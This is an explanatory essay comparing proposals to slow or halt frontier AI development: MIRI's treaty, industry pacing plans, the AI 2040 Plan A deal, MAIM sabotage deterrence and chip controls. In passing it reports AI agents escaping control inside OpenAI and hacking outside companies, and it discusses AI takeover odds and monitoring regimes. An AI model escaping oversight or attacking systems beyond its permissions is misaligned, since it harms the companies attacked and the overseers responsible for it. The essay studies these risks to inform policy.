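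Articles V to VII deal with chips because code is much easier to hide. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Owners could keep their chips and run approved work on them, while inspectors and sensors checked what the chips were doing. If the inspectors couldn't tell, the owners would have to switch the chips off. Chip factories would also be monitored, and the Council could cap their yearly output.

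The chip limit reinforces the training limits. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴, so cheating with a small hidden cluster would be slow.

### Limits on research

Compute limits would not be enough on their own, because researchers keep finding ways to train better models with less compute. Article VIII therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also covers research on better AI chips and on methods for spreading training across many small sites. Members could not fund, teach or publish research on the technical body's prohibited list. AI research for a specific use, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

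Under Article IX, each country would set up an agency to advise researchers and punish violations. The United States and China could interview people who used to work on restricted topics, track their employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues also think incentives could help, citing a centre founded in 1994 that gave Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work.

### Enforcement, outsiders and withdrawal

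Article X protects whistleblowers and allows up to twenty short-notice inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. But the Council must unanimously approve each inspection, as well as any finding under Article XI, on disputes, that a member has broken the agreement. As drafted, either superpower could therefore block an inspection of itself or a finding against itself.

The draft compensates by having the two countries gather their own intelligence and letting members act on it. Article XII permits "protective actions" against anyone trying to build superintelligence, member or not. Sanctions and similar measures come first except in emergencies, but the actions can extend to cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. Members would promise not to retaliate against a justified strike, and the Council would review it afterwards.

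Neither China nor the United States seems likely to accept a strike on its own soil as routine treaty enforcement, so an agreement between them would have to be largely self-enforcing. Scher and colleagues think it can be, because they regard the race as "lose-lose" and the gains from cheating as an illusion, which makes the race an assurance game. They include the threat of force partly to deter leaders who disagree.

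Countries that stayed out would face the threat of force, and members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the equipment to make them. Countries that joined could keep using AI under supervision. This would give a country that cares little about extinction a commercial reason to sign.

Leaving would be difficult too. The agreement has no end date, although Article XIII lets the technical body test new models to see whether the limits need changing, and Article XIV requires a review every three years. Under Article XV, a country must give twelve months' notice before withdrawing, compared with three months under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. During that year it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and it remains subject to protective actions afterwards. These terms would bind a present-biased government far more tightly than the nuclear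 treaty does. But Scher and colleagues admit that exit terms are hard to enforce, since sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left that treaty.

### A gradual start

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to adopt all this at once, so they sketch one possible path in six stages. The United States and China would first issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to attack critical infrastructure with AI, and start tracking chips. They would then exchange confidential information about their most consequential systems each year and warn each other of major training runs. In the third stage they would negotiate limits and test ways to check compliance, and in the fourth the full agreement would take effect.

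The fifth stage is for solving the safety problems, and the last is for carefully introducing superintelligence. MIRI's plan would thus prohibit superintelligence for a long time, potentially decades, but MIRI expects that people will eventually build it.

### Starting without the superpowers

Another advocate, eva b, writing on the forum LessWrong, presents an agreement that middle powers, meaning influential countries other than the superpowers, could start without waiting for Washington and Beijing. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. The aim is to push other countries, including the superpowers, into a system of checks like the one in MIRI's Articles IV to IX.

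This plan has some leverage because one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. But an export ban would not affect the chips that American and Chinese developers already have, so it might slow those developers for years without stopping them.

In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026), who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposes national laws instead of a treaty. Every country would license AI developers, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, halt the development of self-improving AI, and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market. The statement came out the week President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. National laws avoid the need for Trump's consent, but a company could still build a dangerous system for its home market.

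### What a halt would cost

Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would have serious drawbacks. The world would lose benefits from more capable AI, and industry and financial markets would suffer. The exceptions for medicine would preserve some of the benefits. But if the cures that Amodei expects within a decade depend on better general-purpose models, the exceptions probably wouldn't preserve all of them.

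The United States would also give up its technological lead, while China would lose only the chance to overtake it. American leaders would therefore sign a treaty only if they feared superintelligence more than they valued being first.

Inspections could expose military or commercial secrets. The draft forbids inspectors to take data away from training sites and allows more automated checks at sensitive facilities. But these protections weaken inspections at military sites, where a country would be most likely to hide a secret project.

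Finally, a government could abuse the power to centralise chips and track researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, since it could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. This argument is persuasive only if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon and to obey its owners. If it is far off, the surveillance would be the more immediate threat to freedom.

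### Better algorithms and existing models

A cap on compute becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today could be trained within the 10²⁴ limit in about two years. The limit on unmonitored chips would have to shrink at the same rate, from 16 H100s to less than one within three years, and ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous.

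The true rate may be much higher. In December 2025 MIRI published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. At 60× per year, the same model would fit under the limit in about seven months.

Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* points out that compute is also a rough guide to danger. Cohere develops AI models itself, so it has an interest in the matter, but Scher and colleagues largely agree. They would rather limit what models can do, but they settle for limiting compute because nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* cites this uncertainty as the reason for setting the limits low.

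Their proposed ban on research is meant to counter the erosion by slowing the improvement in algorithms. If some improvement continued anyway, the technical body could tighten the limits.

That answer doesn't cover models that already exist. The draft lets people keep running them because, in August 2025, those models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. That judgement was soon out of date. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, recount how AI agents got loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July. A treaty signed now would have to control how people use the best existing models, which Scher and colleagues say would require more invasive measures.

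### Policing research

The treaty depends heavily on its research ban, which is hard to enforce. A large secret project needs many specialists and chips, so intelligence agencies would probably notice it. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. Scher also accepted in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, that harmless and dangerous AI work can be difficult to tell apart.

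They reply that few people have the necessary skills. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that only hundreds of people may be critical to frontier development. Most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, so ending the funding and publication of this research would stop much of it. This seems right for the near term, but it assumes that the research needs people. If AI systems do more of the work, as OpenAI intends, there will be fewer researchers to interview and fewer potential whistleblowers.

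American law is another obstacle. The closest precedent is a 1946 act that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it, even in a private laboratory. The Supreme Court has never decided whether that rule violates freedom of speech, and the government dropped a 1979 case against a magazine that planned to describe how a hydrogen bomb works.

### When the halt would end

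The conditions for lifting the halt are vague. Scher and colleagues suggest that safety researchers should first spend years successfully solving alignment problems and agree on methods that would work for superintelligence. They also want strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to build it. World leaders might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. The fifteen articles include none of these conditions, and Scher and colleagues say the details remain open to debate.

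Scher and colleagues argue that the halt should be open-ended because nobody knows how hard alignment is. A five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, they write, but it might not be enough, and leaders can always shorten a long halt. Some AI companies hope to solve alignment sooner by having AI do the research. Scher and colleagues doubt this will work, because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones may be unsafe to rely on.

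Permanently relaxing the ban would require the agreement of both the United States and China, so neither government could relax it alone out of impatience. But either country could also prolong the halt after the other was satisfied that the danger had passed, perhaps because it expected to lose the race that would follow. The other country could then leave the treaty only by giving up the chips it would need to build AI.

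## The view that rivals should agree to slow down and check each other

Another group, which includes some of the people racing to build AI, wants development to continue, but more slowly and with each rival able to check what the others are doing. Its members agree with MIRI that no firm or country can remove the danger by stopping alone. But they don't want to go without the benefits of better AI for decades, and some expect that a complete halt would collapse.

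### A request for tools

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier laboratory to call explicitly for a mechanism to pause AI development worldwide, according to Axios. It disclosed that its Claude models were writing more than 80 per cent of its internal code and warned that AI might be close to building its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

On 28 July, employees of several laboratories issued the statement "Pacing the Frontier". It says that society may need to buy time, that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to slow everyone down together. It therefore asks the US government to back international work on the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but does not ask anyone to slow down yet.

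Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) puts the number of signatories at 1,224. It also reproduces a count from the first evening, which used LinkedIn for the number of staff at each company:

| Company | Signatories | Share of staff | Senior signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | 546 | 9.8% | Dario Amodei, chief executive; Jared Kaplan, chief science officer |
| **OpenAI** | 350 | 3.3% | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist; Mark Chen, chief research officer |
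| **Google and Google DeepMind** | 199 | 1.9% | Jasjeet Sekhon, DeepMind's chief strategy officer; Anca Dragan, its head of AI safety and alignment |

Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed too. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, was not among the signatories. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement as companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

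The wording let people sign without agreeing on how great the danger is or when to act. MIRI's Nate Soares complained that this was "softpedaling", because a reader could take "emerging risks" to mean today's security failures when many signatories had human extinction in mind. Mowshowitz thinks the ambiguity was worth accepting to get so many senior names. The signatures show that many insiders want the option of slowing down, but because the wording is ambiguous, they are much weaker evidence of whether those insiders would use it.

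### Amodei's three steps

Amodei went further on 12 September, arguing that companies must slow down now. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He says he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked outside companies during a test. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He believes that today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

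Under his plan, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. It has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators employee-like access, which lets them examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
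- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic was bound only to the first step, and only by its own promise. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator invited in by a company has no such power.

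Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, questions the thinking behind the third step. Amodei wants to slow down without letting China take the lead, but Bauschard argues that he never shows how a small advantage in AI models would lead to military domination. Bauschard also questions the assumption that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances.

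*AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that four other company heads backed the essay within hours: Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceX, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that developers use, disagreed. Altman had already told reporters in July that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

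Such support is weak evidence that a firm would hold back once its rivals had, because every firm gains from a general slowdown in both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game. The essay did not test whether any firm would. A step that requires a firm to give something up is better evidence.

### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

Anthropic took some steps of that kind in November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that embedded evaluators have started work at the company, and outlines a law for firms at or near the frontier. Parekh summarises its five principles:

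- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government or licensed outside testers would examine models, with the power to block internal training as well as release.
- Embedded evaluators would become compulsory.
- Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
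- Companies could not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability unless safety and security had kept up.

The second principle would resolve much of Karpf's objection by giving the outsiders legal backing. Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

Anthropic is also imposing some limits on itself. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable, although safety and security teams may use it. It has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will not make new frontier models generally available until it has better filters against misuse. More than 100 technical staff are moving to safety and security work, joining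 dozens who had already moved.

Amodei calls these measures experiments, so Anthropic can drop them. The 14-day wait is also short. He proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days for the law, and the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit whose plans are described below, suggests about nine months. The training delay looks like a bigger sacrifice. Amodei says the American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and a firm with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it in six weeks.

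Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but there is no sign in it that investors punished the company for waiting.

### What competition law allows

The firms can't simply agree among themselves to slow down. The Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts normally condemn a deal between competitors to restrict output without weighing its benefits. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to delay their next models, a court might well treat that as a deal to restrict output.

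Safety is a weak defence against an antitrust charge. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Court thought that anyone who wanted an exception for the industry should ask Congress.

The law still allows other kinds of cooperation, and each firm can slow down on its own. Rivals can lobby the government together, as the signatories did in July. They can generally share safety research and help write technical standards, as long as they don't use the meetings to fix prices or output.

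Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July statement, likewise expects antitrust problems. But an antitrust exemption could let the leading firms protect their position. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for one a ruse, and suggest ways to structure safety talks until the US government provides leadership. A law that imposed the same limits on every firm would avoid the antitrust problem, since the firms would be following the law rather than making an agreement with each other.

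The AI Futures Project sees some hope in voluntary agreements if outsiders can produce risk estimates that every firm trusts. Firms could then reduce their risks a little at a time, each watching whether the others did the same, as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The project concedes this would be fragile, because a single defector could send everyone back to racing. An agreement between American firms would also not cover Chinese ones.

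### Plan A

The most detailed plan for including China is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published on 9 July 2026. The project's executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. The plan is a story in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In its announcement, the project describes the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction.

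Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, sets out the timetable:

| Year | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|
| **2029** | The United States proposes a deal and China accepts. Companies declare their compute, and all new training stops. |
| **2030** | Training resumes under shared principles. |
| **2035** | AI matches the top human experts in every field, and governments pause further advances. |
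| **2040** | AI systems have earned enough trust for a careful move to superintelligence. |

The deal starts with an inventory of chips. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents (about $100 million worth of chips, measured by computing power relative to Nvidia's H100) declare them. Within a year, governments account for the chips of every company that holds more than 0.001 per cent of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. Each side sends inspectors to the other's data centres and installs devices there to confirm that the chips are running existing models, not training new ones. By the end of the year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 per cent of AI compute.

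Even 1 per cent would be about 2.8 million H100-equivalents on the scenario's figures, whereas MIRI's treaty would allow no unmonitored cluster larger than 16. Plan A can tolerate far more hidden compute because it lets the monitored projects keep advancing, so a secret project would have to outpace them. Alexander (2026), who wrote some of the scenario, uses 1.5 per cent in *Introducing Plan A*. He reports the group's estimate that a secret project with that much compute would need more than a decade to set off a runaway improvement in AI.

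Each country regulates its own companies, without a world regulator, and other countries can see what those companies are doing. Firms must publish almost all of their research, while customers' conversations with AI remain private. Outsiders could then spot a dangerous training method or a model with hidden loyalties, and firms in many countries could catch up with the leaders.

This openness is nearly the opposite of MIRI's approach, which would ban publishing dangerous research. In the comments on AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued that openness would spread any breakthrough that let people build superintelligence on modest hardware. One of the plan's authors replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was willing to consider tighter limits if the political will appeared.

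The plan also aims to keep progress reversible in case the deal fails. It favours advances from bigger data centres over advances from better algorithms, because governments can switch off a data centre but can't take back an algorithm. China would build its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. If the deal broke down, the United States and Canada would move to seize the Chinese chips, and China would destroy them first. The United States would likewise destroy its chips in Mongolia before they could be seized. The plan's term for this is "mutually assured compute destruction".

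### Why the plan stops short of a halt

Alexander gives three main reasons for letting AI advance under the deal instead of stopping it indefinitely. First, arms control agreements tend to break down eventually, so the world should use the time while the deal holds. Second, a secret project gets closer to success every year. Third, better chips and algorithms will eventually make dangerous projects too small for inspectors to find.

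More capable AI could also help with the safety research. In the scenario, researchers use AI systems about as capable as top experts to work on alignment in guarded data centres. *Executive summary: AI 2040 (Plan A)* takes seriously the doubts that Scher and colleagues raise about this approach. It quotes them as saying that people should prefer a halt if they think both that the deal would be stable and that more capable AI would add more danger than help.

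Pacing would also give up much less of AI's benefit than a halt, if the paper is right about the economy. In its scenario, output grows by about 50 per cent in 2032 alone, compared with about 3 per cent in a normal American year. The paper calls these numbers uncertain, but growth even a fraction as fast would deliver many of the medical advances Amodei hopes for.

### The authors' odds

The authors don't expect governments to follow their advice. Five of them estimated how likely each course was, and one, Eli Lifland, estimated how well each would turn out if the United States tried it from early 2029. Hamamoto reports these figures:

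| Course | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Verified slowdown with China (Plan A)** | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| **Sabotage of China's AI programme by force** | 50% | 25% | 8–15% (all forms of sabotage) |
| **US regulation without a deal** | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| **Leading firm spends part of its lead on safety** | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
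| **Race at nearly full speed** | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than racing, sabotage or burning the lead. The odds also change quickly. By late July, its authors gave 5 to 20 per cent odds to Plan A or something like it, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who interviewed Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if governments adopted it.

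If the table's figures are taken at face value, racing carries a 75 per cent risk of an AI takeover, US regulation alone lowers it to 55 per cent, and a deal with China lowers it to 28 per cent. US regulation alone would therefore achieve 20 of the 47 percentage points of reduction, and the other 27 would depend on China.

### Starting with American rules

That helps to explain why the same group soon proposed starting with domestic regulation. In August, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offered four options, none worked out as carefully as Plan A.

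The simplest option is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their compute to serve outside customers. A second option is to require companies to reserve minimum shares of their compute for certain uses. A company with 100,000 chips might have to use at least 70,000 to serve customers and at least 25,000 for safety research, leaving at most 5,000 for anything else, including training better models.

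Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from work that makes AI more capable, so the proposal requires companies to publish nearly everything they do with the safety chips. A company that used the chips to improve its products would pay the whole cost but have to share the results with its competitors. The prospect of competitors free-riding, which normally discourages companies from spending on safety, would here discourage them from cheating.

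The third option bars companies from using a model for AI research until about nine months after they finish training it. The government would choose either this or the division of compute.

The fourth sets a maximum level of risk, which independent assessors would judge. The group thinks this would be the best system if a government ran it well, because it would reward a company for making AI safer as well as for slowing down. But it also relies most on the assessors' judgement, so companies could lobby them and a hostile government could use them against a firm it disliked. As an example, the group suggests a limit of 1 per cent a month on each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe. If three companies ran that risk for eighteen months, the total would be:

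> 1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) = 42 per cent

The group admits that this is "enormously high". US aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight. The group still finds the proposed limit attractive because going at full speed carries a 75 per cent risk in the same example.

The group answers the obvious objection, that China would win, by arguing that slowing the United States would slow China too, because Chinese developers learn a lot from American models and algorithms. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, compared with MIRI's estimate of six months. The United States could speed up again if China came close, and American companies could improve their security during the slowdown to make it harder for China to steal their advanced models.

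Domestic pacing is likely to gain a year at most, but the group thinks an international agreement could gain years or even decades. The group hopes that American rules would either persuade China to adopt similar ones or make a deal easier to reach.

### A quick deal before a stronger one

Both of the group's plans start with a crude measure and replace it later. Plan A starts with a simple ban on new training, because inspectors can check it more easily than detailed safety rules, and the two governments use the time to negotiate the rest. The domestic plan also treats a pause as a stopgap.

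An interim deal between states would be expensive if nobody had prepared for it. Without devices to show that data centres were only serving customers, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips to reassure the other. The devices would let companies keep earning money from existing models. This is a strong practical argument for the July statement's request, even if governments never need a pause.

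Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* (2026) proposes starting instead with narrow duties, limited inspections and concessions that each side can take back. Governments might first share warnings, open some civilian data centres to each other and jointly test for a few catastrophic abilities. The White House took a small step in this direction in September by agreeing with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

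A training ban is a deep agreement that would require the biggest concessions from both governments when they trusted each other least. Friedman's approach would be easier for them to accept, but it might take too long. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, which would leave only two years to build trust.

### Whether the deal would last

Friedman's main objection is that monitoring can reveal a breach but can't give a government a reason to stay in the deal as technology, leaders and relative power change. Plan A gives China access to American research and time to catch up, which Washington would find hard to accept, but Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. Friedman notes that the plan's own analysis gives the agreement a roughly 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within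 ten years.

China might also see no need for a deal. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) points out that China already leads in batteries, robots, electricity and much else, and may not believe that a gap of a few months in AI threatens its future. One of the plan's authors conceded that this would undermine the argument that China would consent, but added that the side that is behind generally has more reason to want a deal, so the United States might become keener if China caught up.

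The same critic complains that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. When the two countries disagree about a risky method in the scenario, the president and Xi Jinping bargain, threaten and shout at each other until they compromise. The author replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design, but that even this arrangement would be better than the current situation.

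Kokotajlo expects the deal to work more like the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union than like a treaty that governments sign and leave alone. Hundreds of officials on each side would be in constant contact, even while the two countries spied on each other. But the wartime alliance had a common enemy, and it ended soon after that enemy's defeat. If one government decided that AI was safe, or that it could win the race, contact between officials would not be enough to preserve the deal.

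That leaves the threat to destroy chips. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch, but a dangerous advance in AI would probably give no such clear signal, and experts might disagree about whether it had happened. A country whose economy depended less on AI could also start destroying chips simply to hurt its rival. Friedman adds that exposed data centres might tempt a government to strike first in a crisis. Destroying the chips would not restore the old balance of power either, since Chinese firms would keep what they had learned from years of published American research.

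### What governments could do with the controls

Plan A would put most of the world's AI use within reach of government monitors. By the 2030s, people might rely on AI to run a business, design a product or plan an election campaign, so a government that could read this traffic would know a great deal about them. The plan promises that companies will keep no record of some conversations, but according to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, that firm guarantee covers only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, while up to 100 billion could run without it. People couldn't avoid monitoring by running an advanced model on their own computers either, because the plan bans the release of new models of that kind.

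One author replied that surveillance would probably be worse if the race continued, since fewer companies and countries would control the best AI and the public would know less about how they trained it. The author also said the plan would still work reasonably well without the ban on releasing models and with many more conversations off the record.

Those changes would help, but governments would have to want them. Under the deal, the United States and China would each watch for secret training by the other, but neither would have much reason to object if the other government read its own citizens' messages.

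## The view that only pressure will restrain rivals

Plan A keeps a threat of force in reserve in case the deal breaks down. Other strategists would begin with threats, because they doubt that the United States and China will hold back just because both are worried. They expect a government to restrain itself only when racing would leave it worse off than stopping, and they disagree about how to bring that about.

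### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that a country with sole control of a superintelligence could overpower every other country. Its rivals could not rely on a promise of peaceful use, so they would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and a government that expects sabotage has less reason to seek sole control.

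The threat applies to any state that seeks sole control, including the United States. The pressure would rise in steps from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres, with wider hostilities as the last resort. Setting out these steps in advance lets a government show growing alarm without going straight to the most dangerous one.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain why they think developers would take the threat seriously. Frontier data centres cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to be hidden easily underground. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could protect itself, but the time and money needed to do so would slow its research.

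The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither superpower would launch a nuclear attack because the other could still destroy it in return. Under MAIM, states threaten to stop a project before it is finished, rather than to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They hope MAIM would hold for some years, until states can check on each other more reliably.

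Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, see a flaw in this. A state that stops voluntarily loses its programme, and so does a state that suffers an attack, so it may as well try. A little algebra shows when they are right. Let W be the payoff from winning the race, H the payoff from holding back, q the chance that sabotage succeeds, and c whatever sabotage costs the victim beyond the loss of the programme. The threat deters only if:

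> q × c > (1 − q) × (W − H)

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, W is 4 and H is 3. If sabotage works 90 per cent of the time, c must be more than 0.11 to deter an attempt. If it works half the time, c must be more than 1. If c is zero, trying is worthwhile unless sabotage is certain to succeed.

In practice c, the cost that sabotage imposes on a racing state, is above zero because a wrecked data centre is expensive. Hendrycks and Khoja add the cost of protecting the project and the prospect of harsher action later. They also think that if a state races anyway, threats can steer it away from the riskiest methods. Still, deterrence weakens quickly if sabotage often fails.

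### Red lines and hidden projects

A threat like this also requires each side to know what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the trigger be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research fully autonomously. David Abecassis, who helped write MIRI's draft treaty, objects that a recursion might be over in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections say it would take months to years, and that states could choose an earlier trigger if necessary.

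They also argue that a red line can be vague. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. But a state knows when it is attacking a power grid, while a laboratory that automates its research little by little may not know when it has gone too far. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes self-improvement as a spectrum with no single threshold. A rival would therefore have to judge from outside how much automation was too much. The paper says that full autonomy is not yet possible but may be near, and Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's code by June.

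Jason Ross Arnold doubts that governments could see enough of a rival's AI work to judge its progress. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he points out that spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm leaves little physical evidence. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior US officials in January 2025 with a model that had needed far less hardware than they expected. Rivals of the United States would also have to monitor at least a dozen American laboratories that work on frontier models, some at several sites. And a spy who can measure a rival's progress can often steal its technology too, so the rival may treat the spying as an attack.

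A government with poor information might bomb or hack a harmless cloud-computing project, or miss a dangerous one. It might also attack early because it fears the other side is about to attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come with any race to superintelligence. They say MAIM would reduce them through talks about red lines, inspections of data centres and a clear escalation ladder. They are partly right, because governments would also be guessing about each other in a race without MAIM. But MAIM requires governments to act on their guesses, so bad intelligence is a bigger problem for it than for a policy that doesn't involve sabotage.

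Sabotage could also lead to war. *The Manhattan Trap* cites a war game about a race to superintelligence in which countries that fell behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict, though what players find plausible may differ from what a government would risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves think that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models.

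### Keeping a commanding lead

Anthropic prefers to keep China far enough behind that American developers have time to be careful. Its policy paper *2028*, published in May 2026, estimates the American lead at several months or more and argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It also argues that in a close race, firms feel pressed to release models without proper testing and governments hesitate to regulate.

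The paper also argues that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. It cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down by at most the length of their lead. A national lead of 18 months would give American firms up to 18 months for safety work. But a firm that paused alone would lose its place to another American firm long before a Chinese one caught up, so the strategy needs a domestic law as well as a lead over China.

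The pressure on Chinese developers is more a standing restriction than a threat. China cannot make enough advanced chips. According to an analysis that Anthropic cites, the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will have only 4 per cent of the total computing power of Nvidia's. Chinese laboratories have stayed close to American ones by smuggling American chips, renting them in data centres abroad, and distilling American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. Anthropic wants Washington to close these routes and promote exports of American AI. These policies would also protect Anthropic from competitors.

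The US has both loosened and tightened its chip controls. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China by replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. On 16 November, Parekh reports, the government began requiring licences for data centres in Malaysia and four other countries to close the rental route.

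Rhodium Group estimated how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese firms under looser and stricter policies:

| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deal-making, with supervised rental of US chips** | 7× | 5× | 3× |
| **Strict enforcement** | 12× | 17× | 5× |

Strict enforcement of chip controls makes a large difference in 2027. By 2030, it might leave the United States with only a fivefold advantage, which looser rules would also give it if China's chip industry did worse than expected. Controls can therefore give the United States more time, but how much depends heavily on China's chip production.

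Controls may also make those factories grow faster. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argued that tighter controls speed up China's path to self-reliance. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* says that the controls introduced under President Biden "turbocharged" China's drive to make its own technology. Anthropic replies that Beijing launched its big chip programmes years before the controls, and that Chinese executives still cite a shortage of compute as a main constraint. Both claims could be true, because a government that always wanted its own chips may now want them more urgently. Steinfeld (2025) took the controls' goals as given and concluded that in many ways the controls miss them or risk missing them.

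### Bargaining with trade

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, and Peter Salib, a law professor, want pressure to lead to a deal. After DeepSeek's success, Goldstein and Salib (2025) recommended international collaboration in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*. By October 2026, they thought collaboration would require pressure. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that puts it "permanently in second place", so the United States should be prepared to threaten "throttling" to bring about a mutual deal.

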